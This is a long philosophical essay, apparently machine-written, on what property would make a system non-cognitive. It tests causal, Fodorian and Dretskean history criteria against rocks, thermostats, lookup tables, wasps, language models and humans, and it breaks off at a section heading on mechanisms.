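# Criteria for what counts as a non-cognitive system in the debate over machine cognition

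## The question and the thermostat dispute

A non-cognitive system is a system in which no cognition takes place: none of its processes is a case of perceiving, remembering, reasoning, planning or anything else of that family. Rocks are the plainest example, and most people would add thermostats, calculators and light switches. Why a given thing belongs on that list is harder to say. The question has become pressing because of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who deny that these programs have any cognition often compare them with some humbler machine, and the comparison usually runs like this:

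1. Thermostats have no cognition.
2. Language models are like thermostats in the relevant respect.
3. So language models have no cognition.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, drew a comparison of this kind long before chatbots became fluent. A programmed computer, the American philosopher wrote, understands exactly what his car and his adding machine understand, which is nothing. (He had a separate argument for this, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for arranging Chinese symbols without understanding any of them.)

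The three-line argument is valid if "the relevant respect" means whatever makes a thermostat non-cognitive, but someone then has to say what that is. A similarity alone isn't enough, since a language model and a thermostat both run on electricity, and so, in a sense, does a brain. The argument needs a condition that both sides accept as sufficient to make a system non-cognitive. A thermostat might lack cognition because ordinary physical causes account for everything it does, because it is a mechanism, because it is too simple or too inflexible, or because nothing inside it represents anything. Each of these criteria has its own difficulties. The first premise is also open to dispute, since some serious writers have said that thermostats do have beliefs.

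### Language models and the two sides

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large collection of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how it turns text into more text. The text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. At every layer it revises the numbers for one token in the light of the others, so that in "The student chose the class because it was easy" the numbers for "it" come to reflect the link with "class". At the end it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary as the possible next one:

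P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the model might give the highest probability to "be". The program adds a likely token to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

The weights come from training. In the first stage, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's error in predicting the next token, over a body of text that can run to trillions of words. In the second stage, developers train the network further on sample conversations and on replies that people have ranked, so that it follows instructions and behaves as a helpful assistant.

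Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call the two sides inflationism and deflationism. Inflationists hold that at least some attributions of mental states or capacities to language models are correct, while deflationists hold that all of them are mistaken. A single correct attribution, however modest, would therefore make inflationism true. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that this division is rough. Many writers take a side only about one capacity. For example, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller deny that language models understand meaning, and Anders Søgaard argues that they do.

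Inflationists differ a good deal. At the strong end, *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) argues that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Grzankowski and colleagues defend modest inflationism, the view that people's readiness to credit chatbots with knowledge, beliefs and desires is evidence in favour of doing so, though later findings could overturn that evidence. They limit this view to mental states that have a plausible undemanding account. For example, a belief can be treated as an inner state that has a content and plays the usual part of a belief in producing behaviour. This account may leave out the emotion and self-awareness involved in human belief, but Grzankowski and colleagues hold that a system which satisfied it would still have a real, though leaner, mental state. They are much more cautious about conscious experience.

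Henry Shevlin, who co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*, describes a family of deflationist "mindless machines" views in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026). Their proponents regard every attribution of mentality to a language model as false and inappropriate. Many rely on debunking arguments, which explain a system's behaviour in a way meant to remove the reason for attributing cognition to it. The best known are the "just an X" arguments, such as the claim that a language model is just autocomplete.

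Inflationists, like deflationists, need a standard for what counts as a non-cognitive system. Grzankowski and colleagues begin their case for chatbots by contrasting them with a rock, a puddle of mud and a program that gives canned replies to simple questions. They also mention ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's very simple chatbot of the 1960s, as a system that might dupe someone into seeing a mind where there is none. These are paradigm cases, examples that fix what a word applies to before anyone has agreed on a definition. An inflationist who says that ChatGPT is cognitive and ELIZA is not has drawn a line somewhere between them, and a critic can fairly ask where. The two sides have no common way of answering, and Cappelen and Dever suggest that this lack of consensus about how to find out is the only thing everyone in the debate would agree on.

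### Systems, processes and consciousness

The thermostat argument is about whole systems, which are easily confused with the single processes within them. A person is a cognitive system, but sneezing and digestion are not cognitive processes. A system counts as cognitive if some of its processes are cognitive, and as non-cognitive only if none are. Showing that a system is non-cognitive therefore takes more evidence, because it requires ruling out every process in the system, whereas a single cognitive process is enough to show that the system is cognitive. For example, a routine splits text into tokens before a language model predicts anything. Probably nobody regards this step as cognition, but that does not show that the model as a whole is non-cognitive.

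Searle uses the difference between a person and a person's parts. Some critics of his Chinese room thought experiment replied that the man does not understand Chinese but that some larger system, or some subsystem inside him, does. Searle answered that, at some level of description, his stomach processes information too. He saw no way to exclude the stomach, heart and liver if taking input, running a program and producing output were enough for understanding. Whether or not his answer succeeds, the stomach is a useful example because it is a non-cognitive thing, if anything is, inside a cognitive one.

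Cognition also needs to be distinguished from consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. Psychologists routinely study unconscious perception and unconscious language processing, as *Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes, and comparative psychologists explain insect behavior in psychological terms without assuming that insects feel anything. "Cognition" here carries no implication of experience, so a finding that language models are not conscious would leave open whether they reason or remember. In later work, however, Searle made consciousness a condition of any genuine mental content, and someone who agrees with him will treat the two questions as one. But that is a substantive theory, and an opponent who rejects it has no reason to accept what it implies about machines.

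### The beliefs of a thermostat

A simple thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off accordingly. Older models measure the temperature with a strip made of two metals. One metal expands more than the other as the room warms, so the strip bends and opens or closes an electrical contact. If the setting is 20 degrees, the thermostat might turn the heating off at 21 and on at 19. Between those temperatures it leaves the heating as it is, which prevents the furnace from switching on and off every few moments.

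John McCarthy, a computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made the thermostat famous among philosophers. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) ascribed to it three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribed to it one goal, that the room should be OK. He expressed belief as a predicate B(s, p), which is true when the machine, in state s, believes the sentence p. The pairing is obvious for the thermostat, which is assigned one belief for each of its three conditions.

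By McCarthy's criteria, a good ascription gives the machine consistent beliefs that arise from observation and lead it to act in ways that would achieve its goals, so not every pairing of states with sentences qualifies. If two ascriptions account equally well for what the machine does, the one with fewer beliefs is better. McCarthy points out that under this rule stones have no beliefs, because they do not change or behave. Under the same rule, the thermostat has very few. It has no opinion about the weather, or even about whether the heating is on, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. Nor does it need to understand the concept of "too cold", since those are the words we use to describe its state.

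McCarthy calls an ascription *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about a machine that it would express about a person, and *useful* when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He concedes that engineers can understand a simple thermostat well without talk of belief, and says that he defends the legitimacy of the ascription partly as a provocation. He still finds some use for it, because thermostats measure and represent temperature in different ways, but the same three beliefs can be ascribed to all of them. He also gives an example from his own house. The upstairs was too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat had a false belief about the water. Neither thermostat was at fault. A stuck valve had prevented a controller from turning off the flow of hot water.

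The story shows that mental vocabulary can guide a search for a fault. It probably doesn't show more than that, since "the sensor may be reading low" would have led the plumber to the same place.

Searle had read the paper and disagreed with it. He accepts that we say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, or that a door knows when to open. We find it natural to describe tools in mental terms, he explains, because they are extensions of our purposes. But he considers this usage metaphorical and thinks nothing philosophical follows from it. In his view, the study of the mind starts from such facts as that humans have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not. He therefore treats the thermostat as a counterexample to any theory that denies this.

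Searle admits that he asserts this without argument. He is relying purely on a paradigm case, so he can persuade only those who already agree about the case. He does go on to offer two considerations. First, he challenges readers to think hard about what it would take for the "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which would have a content, could be true or false, and could be strong or weak, dogmatic or hesitant. Second, he argues that a science of the mind ought to tell us what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and that if McCarthy were right, the mind would be everywhere. He adds that the distinction must be a fact about the systems themselves, because otherwise any observer could declare hurricanes mental and people non-mental at will.

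McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that this rested on a misunderstanding. He had never held that all machines have beliefs, and he explicitly excluded telephones, light switches and calculators. He would ascribe beliefs to a system only when doing so best expresses what someone knows about it. For example, he considered it a proper use of a child's concepts for an adult to tell the child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. He compared the triviality of the example to that of the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to deal with empty sets and sets of one member, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be a poor one.

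McCarthy has the stronger case on the charge that mind would be everywhere. His 1979 paper already denied that stones have beliefs, and a note in it observes that cars, though more complex than thermostats, are hard to credit with beliefs or goals. He is more vulnerable to Searle's other objection, that a science of the mind would be ruined if having a mind depended on the observer. If a thermostat has beliefs when someone's knowledge of it is best expressed that way, then whether it has beliefs depends partly on who is describing it, since a child needs to mention beliefs and a heating engineer doesn't. McCarthy himself writes in the reply that thermostats are *sometimes* such systems. This is close to the dependence on the observer that Searle objected to, and the short reply does not address it.

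The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts a version of that dependence and builds a theory on it. Taking what he calls the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent and predicting its behaviour from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is a believer in the full sense of the word, and no deeper internal fact separates real believers from the rest. *Dennett's Ark*, a review of his work in the London Review of Books, reports that he occasionally extends the stance even to a thermostat. According to the review, the reason for adopting the stance is that it yields the right predictions and no other stance would work as well.

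That last clause is a problem for the thermostat case. One alternative is the design stance, in which we predict a thing's behaviour from what its makers built it to do. Knowing that a thermostat is built to keep a room near 20 degrees is enough to predict all of its normal behaviour, and adding that it *wants* the room at 20 degrees predicts nothing more. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes a related point with what it calls a unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory cues, and no single chemical or physiological account covers just those behaviours. The explanation that it wants food and does what it thinks will provide food unifies them. A thermostat has only one sort of input and one switch, and a single mechanical explanation already covers everything it does.

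So a follower of Dennett could reach either verdict on the thermostat without changing the theory, because the verdict depends on facts about prediction. Searle could not, because he treats the thermostat as a test case that his theory must get right.

### When people dispute the standard example

Belief is only part of cognition, and McCarthy might have declined to say whether a thermostat is a cognitive system, since he preferred to consider mental qualities one at a time. In a later draft, McCarthy (1983) argued against treating mind as a yes-or-no matter. If we define mind by most of the qualities of the human mind, he argued, present machines will not qualify, and we lose whatever help everyday psychology could give us in understanding them. Still, a device that forms beliefs by observation and acts on them is doing something similar in kind to perceiving. Anyone who takes the thermostat's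 three beliefs literally needs a further argument to classify it as non-cognitive.

On McCarthy's view, the first premise of the opening argument is false, so the argument proves nothing against him. If language models are like thermostats in the relevant respect, and thermostats have a few simple beliefs, then the comparison even supports inflationism.

A deflationist could give up the thermostat and start from a less controversial example. The two sides agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Searle denies beliefs to telephones and adding machines, McCarthy denies them to telephones and calculators, and no one in the dispute claims that a rock has an inner life. But the less controversial an example is, the less it resembles the disputed case. A rock does nothing that anyone would try to explain by a belief, and the premise that language models are relevantly like rocks would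 need a great deal of support.

A calculator computes, and both Searle and McCarthy exclude it, but their different reasons make it a poor compromise. Searle holds that only something with causal powers equal to those of a brain could have mental states, and that running a program never supplies those powers. McCarthy excludes a calculator only because talk of belief is not the best way to express what anyone knows about it. Searle's reason also excludes a language model, but McCarthy's may well allow one, because people often succeed in predicting what a chatbot will say by treating it as an assistant with certain knowledge and aims. Two people can agree about every example on a list and still disagree about the next one if they had different reasons for the earlier ones. Adding more agreed examples will not fix this, because a shared standard requires agreement on the reason.

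### A sufficient condition, not a definition

It might seem that nobody could agree on such a standard without first agreeing on what cognition is, and philosophers have not managed that, although the search for a "mark of the cognitive", a set of conditions each necessary and together sufficient, has gone on for years. Fortunately the standard can be weaker. Write C for "has cognition" and S for the proposed property. A definition of cognition by some condition D has to hold in both directions:

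x has C if and only if x has D.

A standard of non-cognition has to hold in only one:

if x has S, then x does not have C.

Arithmetic offers a parallel. No even number greater than 2 is prime, so we can rule out 4,718 without a general test for primes. This rule doesn't apply to 9, but 9 is not prime either. Similarly, a system that doesn't meet a standard for non-cognition is not necessarily cognitive. An inflationist who shows that language models lack property S has removed one argument that they are non-cognitive, but has not yet given an argument that they are cognitive.

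Anyone who accepts the standard also accepts a necessary condition of cognition, because "whatever has S lacks cognition" is logically equivalent to "whatever has cognition lacks S". For example, if lacking internal representations is enough to make a thing non-cognitive, then cognition requires internal representations, which some people will dispute. A single necessary condition requires less agreement than a full definition, but it still needs a defence.

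### Four tests and six systems

The four tests below are a provisional way to judge the criteria in the following sections. They do not come from any of the works discussed above.

1. The standard covers the agreed non-cognitive cases.
2. It does not cover humans.
3. People can apply it without first deciding the disputed case.
4. It comes with an account of why the property excludes cognition.

The first test comes from how people use the standard, not from logic alone. A merely sufficient condition may miss some non-cognitive things, as the rule about even numbers misses 9. But to argue that a language model is non-cognitive *in the way that* a calculator is, someone needs a property that the calculator also has. People disagree about whether a thermostat is non-cognitive, so a standard that covers it is no more convincing to someone like McCarthy, and one that misses it has not clearly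 failed. The rock and the calculator are clearer test cases.

Inflationists and deflationists agree that people perceive and reason, so a property that people share with thermostats cannot rule out cognition. Several popular criteria have difficulty meeting this requirement.

The third test is whether a criterion avoids circularity. "Lacks any real understanding" would count rocks as non-cognitive and humans as cognitive, but it would be useless because no one could apply it to a language model without already having settled the question in dispute. A usable criterion depends on something both sides can check together, such as how a system is built or how its behaviour changes when its circumstances do.

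The property of having had no parents shows why the fourth test is needed. Rocks, thermostats, calculators and language models all have this property, no human has it, and anyone can apply it without a view about machine cognition. It passes the first three tests and leads to the deflationist's conclusion, but hardly anyone would be persuaded, because nobody has explained why a thing without parents could not reason. Some philosophers think that mental content requires an evolutionary history, which might supply an explanation. In that case, any persuasive force would come from the explanation, and the lack of parents would only indicate that it applies.

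Six systems serve as the test cases throughout.

| System | Why it is included | Where opinion stands |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | It neither responds nor regulates anything | Agreed to be non-cognitive |
| Thermostat | It senses one quantity and acts on it | Searle denies it beliefs; McCarthy ascribes three |
| Lookup table | Its replies can be excellent although it works nothing out | Usually an example of performance without intelligence |
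| Digger wasp | It is a living animal with a reputation for rigid routines | Open to dispute |
| Language model | It is the case that the whole argument is about | Inflationists and deflationists disagree |
| Human | It is the standard example of a cognitive system | Agreed to be cognitive |

A lookup table is a stored list that pairs each possible input with an output, so the machine using it never has to work out an answer. The philosopher Ned Block imagined one large enough to hold a conversation. His machine, now known as Blockhead, searches a database of all possible exchanges for what its partner has just typed and returns the matching reply. Block meant it as a counterexample to the Turing test, which judges a machine's intelligence by its conversation alone. Millière and Buckner explain why language models are not literally machines of this type, though sceptics sometimes describe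 them as if they were. The models memorise some passages of their training text word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they produce sentences that appear nowhere in that text.

The digger wasp stocks its nest with prey for its young. Philosophers have often repeated an account in which the wasp goes through the same steps each time an experimenter moves the prey, and many readers have taken this as an example of behaviour without thought. But the wasp's nervous system is far more complicated than anything in a thermostat, so the wasp may count as non-cognitive under a criterion based on inflexibility but not under one based on simplicity.

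## Causation as the criterion

An engineer can explain what a thermostat does by describing its metal strip, its contact and the current, and a belief about the temperature seems to add nothing to that explanation. On the simplest causal criterion, which generalises from cases like this, a system is non-cognitive if causes alone account for everything it does.

The criterion classifies a rock warming in the sun and a calculator adding two numbers as non-cognitive, as expected, but it classifies people the same way. When someone lifts a cup, nerve signals make muscles contract and the muscles move the arm, and few philosophers of mind now think this chain needs a non-physical cause. The plain version of the criterion therefore fails unless human action is somehow special.

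### Reasons among the causes

One proposal is that people act for reasons and reasons are not causes. Donald Davidson argued against this in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), using an argument that depends on the word "because". Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the example of a person who opened a window because he wanted fresh air and thought opening it would help. Suppose he also wanted to hear a band in the street and knew that opening the window would help with that too. Both desires make sense of what he did, but he may have acted on only one. According to Davidson, the difference is that the desire for air, together with the matching belief, caused him to open the window, and the desire for music did not.

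If Davidson is right that a reason can be a cause, the phrase "causes alone" has two readings. It may mean that physical causes are sufficient for the behaviour, which is true of people and doesn't exclude reasons from those causes. Or it may mean that none of the causes is a reason. The second reading correctly excludes people, but nobody can apply it to a language model without first deciding whether the model has reasons.

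Some philosophers still explain action without causes, but their theories don't make the criterion work. If anything, taking causation out of the explanation of action makes people and thermostats seem more alike. Grigore (2025) discusses a theory on which an action compensates for something the agent perceives as lacking, as a thermostat or a helmsman makes corrections. Grigore objects that the theory needs a clearer account of compensation before it can distinguish an action from a random event or an ordinary causal effect. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* tries to avoid the question of whether belief-desire explanations are causal, and it also illustrates their structure with a thermostat, which "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will bring this about, and closes it.

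### The exclusion argument

A deflationist might accept that reasons would have to be causes, and argue that the physical causes leave no room for them. Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument has this form. In outline:

1. Every bodily movement has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Bodily movements do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
3. Mental states are distinct from physical states.
4. So mental states do not cause bodily movements.

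The second premise denies that ordinary actions are like a death in which two assassins hit the victim at the same instant.

This argument would supply the step that the plain criterion lacks, from "physical causes are enough" to "nothing mental contributes". But its premises are about human bodies, so anyone who applies it to a language model also has to accept that thirst never makes a person drink. Grzankowski and colleagues observe that many philosophers would rather say that actions have two sufficient causes. They quote Jerry Fodor, who wrote that if his wants and itches caused nothing, "practically everything I believe about anything is false". Cappelen and Dever make the more practical objection that anyone who says statistical text prediction explains everything a language model does has to show that it does. As far as they know, nobody can do this or produce the equivalent for a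 human brain.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish the deflationist's claim, because it shows only that mental states cause no movements, and a creature could have mental states that cause nothing. Kim himself preferred to give up the third premise, at least for beliefs and desires. If a belief is whatever inner state plays a certain causal role, then the neural state that plays that role in a person *is* the belief, so they are not competing causes. But some state of a trained network might also play that role.

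### Two accounts of causation

This section has not yet defined "cause", and a stricter account might separate thermostats from people where the loose notion does not. Two of the best-known accounts lead to different conclusions.

James Woodward's interventionist account, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), says roughly this:

X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y.

An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only by way of X. Pushing a barometer's needle to "storm" does not bring on a storm, so the needle predicts the weather without causing it. Pushing a thermostat's strip against its contact does turn on the heating, so the strip's position is a cause. A person's belief can be a cause in the same way. If a false forecast makes a woman believe that it will rain, and she takes an umbrella for that reason, her belief is a cause of what she does. Associations inside a language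 model can also be causes. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers changed a model's internal association for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin. The model then wrote that a walker passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

Woodward's account suits mental causes better than Kim's argument does, because it requires only that changing the belief would make a difference. Philosophers disagree about whether it answers Kim, since no one can change a belief while leaving the brain exactly as it was.

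Wesley Salmon looked for causation in physical processes. In his 1984 account, a causal process is one that can carry a mark. A rolling ball that picks up a scratch keeps it, but a spot of torchlight moving across a wall is red only while it passes over a piece of red glass. Salmon later replaced marks with conserved quantities such as energy and momentum. The currents in a thermostat, the signals in a nerve and the charges in the chips that run a language model all carry energy.

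The two accounts disagree about causation by interruption. When a thermostat's strip bends away from its contact, the current stops and the heating goes off. Woodward can straightforwardly call the bending a cause, but Salmon has difficulty doing so because nothing travels from the strip to the furnace. The same difficulty arises in brains, because neurons work partly by preventing one another from firing.

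### Fodor and the paramecium

A better causal criterion would have to take into account which causes a system responds to. Fodor proposed one, and Silvers (1989) explains why in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*. Fodor's theory of mind relies on inner representations, and critics complained that it gave no principled way to tell which things have them. Without one, nothing would justify denying representations even to paper clips.

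Fodor replied in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986). A paramecium is a single-celled organism that lives in water and moves in response to simple stimuli. Fodor's reply depends on a distinction between *nomic* and *nonnomic* properties. A property is nomic if things fall under laws of nature because they have it. Temperature and mass are nomic, while being a crumpled shirt is nonnomic. The laws of physics apply to a crumpled shirt because of its mass or chemical makeup, not because it is a crumpled shirt.

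People nevertheless respond to crumpled shirts, for example by ironing them. This is puzzling if no law connects the shirt's being crumpled with the ironing. Fodor's solution is that the person's senses register nomic properties, such as the pattern of light from the cloth, and the person infers from these that a crumpled shirt is there. A law can then connect *representing something as a crumpled shirt*, given the person's other mental states, with getting out the iron. Thermostats and paramecia need no such intermediate step, because everything they do depends lawfully on the temperature or light they detect. So they have no mental representations, and if cognition requires representations, as Fodor believed, they have no cognition.

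This criterion separates thermostats from people and comes with an explanation of why the property matters, but it is hard to apply. On Fodor's own account, the light is enough to produce the inner state, which leads to the ironing, so each act of ironing can be explained without mentioning shirts. To tell whether a creature is responding to the shirt or only to properties that usually accompany shirts, we seem to need to know already whether it represents shirts. Fodor thought it obvious that people see shirts and not merely patterns of light. He may well be right, but an inflationist can say just as confidently that ChatGPT responds to jokes and not merely to patterns of tokens.

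Experiments help up to a point. Budding recalls an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses but was relying on a watermark that appeared on all the horse pictures in its training set. Testing the classifier on pictures without the watermark would expose this. However, no experiment can remove *every* lower-level feature that goes with being a horse and still leave a horse in the picture. This limit applies to experiments on human subjects as well as on networks.

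A lookup table raises a different problem for Fodor's criterion. Block's conversation machine would answer a joke with a witty reply, and no law of nature mentions jokes. Either the machine has representations, which hardly anyone believes, or whoever filled in the table did the responding. The second answer is more plausible, but it appeals to the machine's origin, which is not part of Fodor's criterion. Silvers concludes that Fodor's arguments are provocative but that counterexamples leave them inconclusive.

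### How an inner state gets its job

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) makes origins central. It starts from the difference between an arm's rising and a person's raising it. Dretske holds that a piece of behaviour is a whole process in which an inner state C causes a movement M. Such a process has two kinds of cause. The *triggering cause* sets it off, and the *structuring cause* is what made the system such that C leads to M rather than to something else. In Ludwig's example, a fall in temperature below 68°F triggers a thermostat to turn on a heater, but the structuring cause is whatever somebody did, perhaps years ago, to connect the thermostat to the heater rather than to the washing machine. Dretske's *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* illustrates the distinction with a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and hardware and programming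 are its structuring causes.

This gives reasons a task that does not compete with biology. Events in the brain trigger a movement, while facts about what an inner state stands for help to explain why the brain has the connections it has. Dretske builds up "standing for" in two stages. First, a state C *indicates* a condition F if, given fixed background conditions, F is certain whenever C occurs:

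P(F | C) = 1

Indication cannot be mistaken, so it isn't yet representation. C comes to *represent* F when it gains the function of indicating F, which happens in this way:

C represents F if and only if C came to control some movement because C indicated F.

The state can now go wrong, since it may occur later without F and fail to do its job.

A rat that learns to press a lever when a tone sounds would satisfy the condition. Some state in its brain indicates the tone, and because pressing the lever at that moment brings food, the state gradually comes to control the pressing. Dretske identified the rat's basic desire for food with its tendency to form such links when they lead to food. A thermostat's strip also has its job because of what it indicates, and Dretske was willing to call this representation. But the thermostat's maker chose the strip for the maker's own reasons. Dretske looked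 to a system's own learning to explain its behaviour by its own beliefs. That standard separates thermostats from people, in whom the contents of inner states help to explain behaviour.

Ludwig argues that the explanation fails, mainly because C already causes M by the time it has the function of indicating F, so the function cannot explain why C causes M. C's earlier indication of F explains this, and indication is not representation. He also points out that the same belief can lead to almost any behaviour. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may return the insult, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. Past training that linked the belief to one of these reactions would not explain why he now has another. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) describes a widespread complaint that Dretske explains why one type of state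 causes one type of movement, when critics wanted to know how content matters on each occasion.

Despite these objections, asking whether a state acquired its function through learning is still a sensible way to sort systems. But the objections weaken the reason for caring about the answer. If content explains nothing even in a creature with the right history, then lacking that history is a weaker reason to call a machine non-cognitive.

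### Does training supply the history?

Training, rather than a programmer, determines how a language model's inner states affect its outputs. It rewards whatever improves prediction, so a state that carries useful information gains influence over the output partly because it carries that information. Training can also replace one method with another. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes models trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, that first memorised particular examples and later switched to a general method.

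Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models have the history they need for their inner states to be about the world. They start from a puzzle by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner could go from word to word forever without finding out what any of them refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution is a causal history that connects a system to the world, which they find especially in models further trained on human feedback. People who rate answers care whether the answers are true, so this training pushes the model to match its output to the facts. They do not claim that such models understand anything or have cognitive properties.

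*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) is more doubtful that the first stage of training gives the network any function involving the world. This stage rewards the network only for predicting text, so if every document in the training set had placed Paris in Spain, the network would have been rewarded for doing the same. The article reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière seem to share this doubt about models that have had no further training. The two answers are therefore closer than they first appear, and much of the disagreement is about how far a comparatively short final stage can change the function of states formed earlier.

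Both answers are about the world beyond text, but Dretske's condition does not require a state to represent anything beyond text. A French sentence is part of the environment, just as a cold room is. If a state inside a network gained control over the output because it indicated that the text was in French, that state meets the condition, even though it represents only a fact about text. A deflationist who wants to show that *nothing* in the network is cognitive has to exclude such states too. One way is to insist on the strict requirement of certainty, since few features of a text guarantee anything. But human senses are also fallible, so a requirement strict enough to exclude the network's states might exclude ours.

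The stronger negative argument is that training serves the developers' purposes rather than the network's. Developers choose the target, as thermostat makers do, and a lower error rate does the network no obvious good. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, held that computers do not process information in the true sense, because symbols must have some relevance for the thing that manipulates them. Elsewhere he claimed that people respond to the meaning of symbols, and machines only to the symbols. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, replied that even for people, having a meaning is not one of a symbol's causal properties. That reply seems right about meaning, but it doesn't address relevance. A child who learns multiplication only because a teacher hands out stickers still has knowledge of their own, but the child *wants* the stickers. Whether a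 falling error rate could matter to a network in a comparable way is close to the question the criterion was meant to settle.

The table applies the three criteria to all six systems. "Yes" means the system has the property and so counts as non-cognitive under that criterion.

| System | Causes alone account for it | It responds only to nomic properties (Fodor) | No inner state got its job through the system's own learning (Dretske) |
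|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes; the maker chose the strip |
| Lookup table | Yes | Unclear, if it answers jokes | Yes; someone else filled it in |
| Digger wasp | Yes | Disputed | Yes for inherited routines, no for anything it learns |
| Language model | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Human | Yes | No | No |

### Histories of communication

Emily Bender and colleagues set a different history requirement in their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, one of the best-known attacks on claims about language models. In a passage that Grzankowski and colleagues quote, Bender and her co-authors argue that no intention to communicate lies behind generated text, and that the text does not draw on any picture of the world or of what a reader is thinking. Their reason is that nothing in a language model's training involved telling its thoughts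 to anyone, and that it has no ability to do this. On this account, readers who find meaning in the text supply it themselves.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam described a comparable case, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and doesn't intend to draw him, and Putnam concluded that the line on its own does not depict him. The line's history seems to matter, because we would say the same line depicted Churchill if a cartoonist had drawn it.

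Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a network plausibly learns to represent people's intentions while predicting what they write, and that this is more plausible still when developers train it on a signal that estimates human preferences. Showing that it has not learned to do so means proving a negative. They also doubt that anyone can yet say which histories a given mental capacity requires.

Even if Bender and colleagues are right about meaning, a communicative history is a poor standard for cognition in general. A newborn and an animal that lives alone have never shared a thought with a listener, but both may perceive and remember. Lacking this history might show that a system doesn't mean anything by its words, but it wouldn't rule out other kinds of cognition in the system.

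### Swampman

Davidson himself supplied the standard test of history requirements in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). He imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body, and by pure coincidence the tree's molecules rearrange themselves into an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate, which he calls Swampman, walks out of the swamp and appears to recognise Davidson's friends and to write philosophy, and no one can tell the difference.

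Davidson thought that Swampman, a physical duplicate of Davidson created by chance, could not recognise Davidson's friends, because he had never met them, and could not mean what Davidson meant by "house", because he had never learned the word. On Dretske's view, Swampman would also begin with no beliefs, because none of his internal states would have acquired its function through learning.

Many people find this incredible. Ludwig uses a similar case against Dretske: suppose you became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes. You would still explain what he did by his reasons, and you would be even less inclined to stop doing so if the person were you. If you reach for a glass of water because you are thirsty, learning that you are five minutes old doesn't seem to change why you reached.

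Defenders of history requirements can answer that the same thing happens elsewhere in biology. A malformed heart that cannot pump is still a heart, and its ancestry explains why it ought to pump. By that reasoning, Swampman has no heart in the strict sense, only an organ exactly like one. If we can accept that, perhaps we can also accept that he has no beliefs in the strict sense. The analogy is fair, but it supports a claim about how to classify organs and inner states, and Swampman's organ moves his blood however we classify it.

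Some cognitive states require a past. Swampman cannot remember Davidson's wedding, however vividly he seems to, because he was not there. But if he adds 17 and 25 and gets 42, it is much harder to say why he would need a past for this to count as reasoning. That one process is enough to cast doubt on using the lack of a history as a criterion for non-cognition. Swampman's lack of a history also matters less over time. Within an hour of leaving the swamp he will have learned where the road is, and even Dretske could credit him with that.

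The Swampman thought experiment also applies to networks. Suppose a computer set a network's weights at random and, by an equally unlikely coincidence, arrived at exactly the weights of a trained language model. An ordinary copy descends from the trained model and might inherit the functions of its states, but this accidental duplicate has no such history. It would still assign the same probabilities to the same next tokens, by the same steps, as the trained network. Someone who accepts a history requirement and thinks that training satisfies it has to say that the trained network represents things and that its duplicate does not.

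## What counts as a mechanism, and which systems have one

A thermostat controls the heating because of what its strip, contact and wires do and how they are arranged. A deflationist who no longer relies on causation in general could appeal to this arrangement instead, and say that a system is non-cognitive if a mechanism produces its behaviour. Whether that criterion excludes cognition depends on what a mechanism is, and the word's meaning has changed considerably since philosophers first compared the world to a clock.

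### From clockwork to the new mechanists

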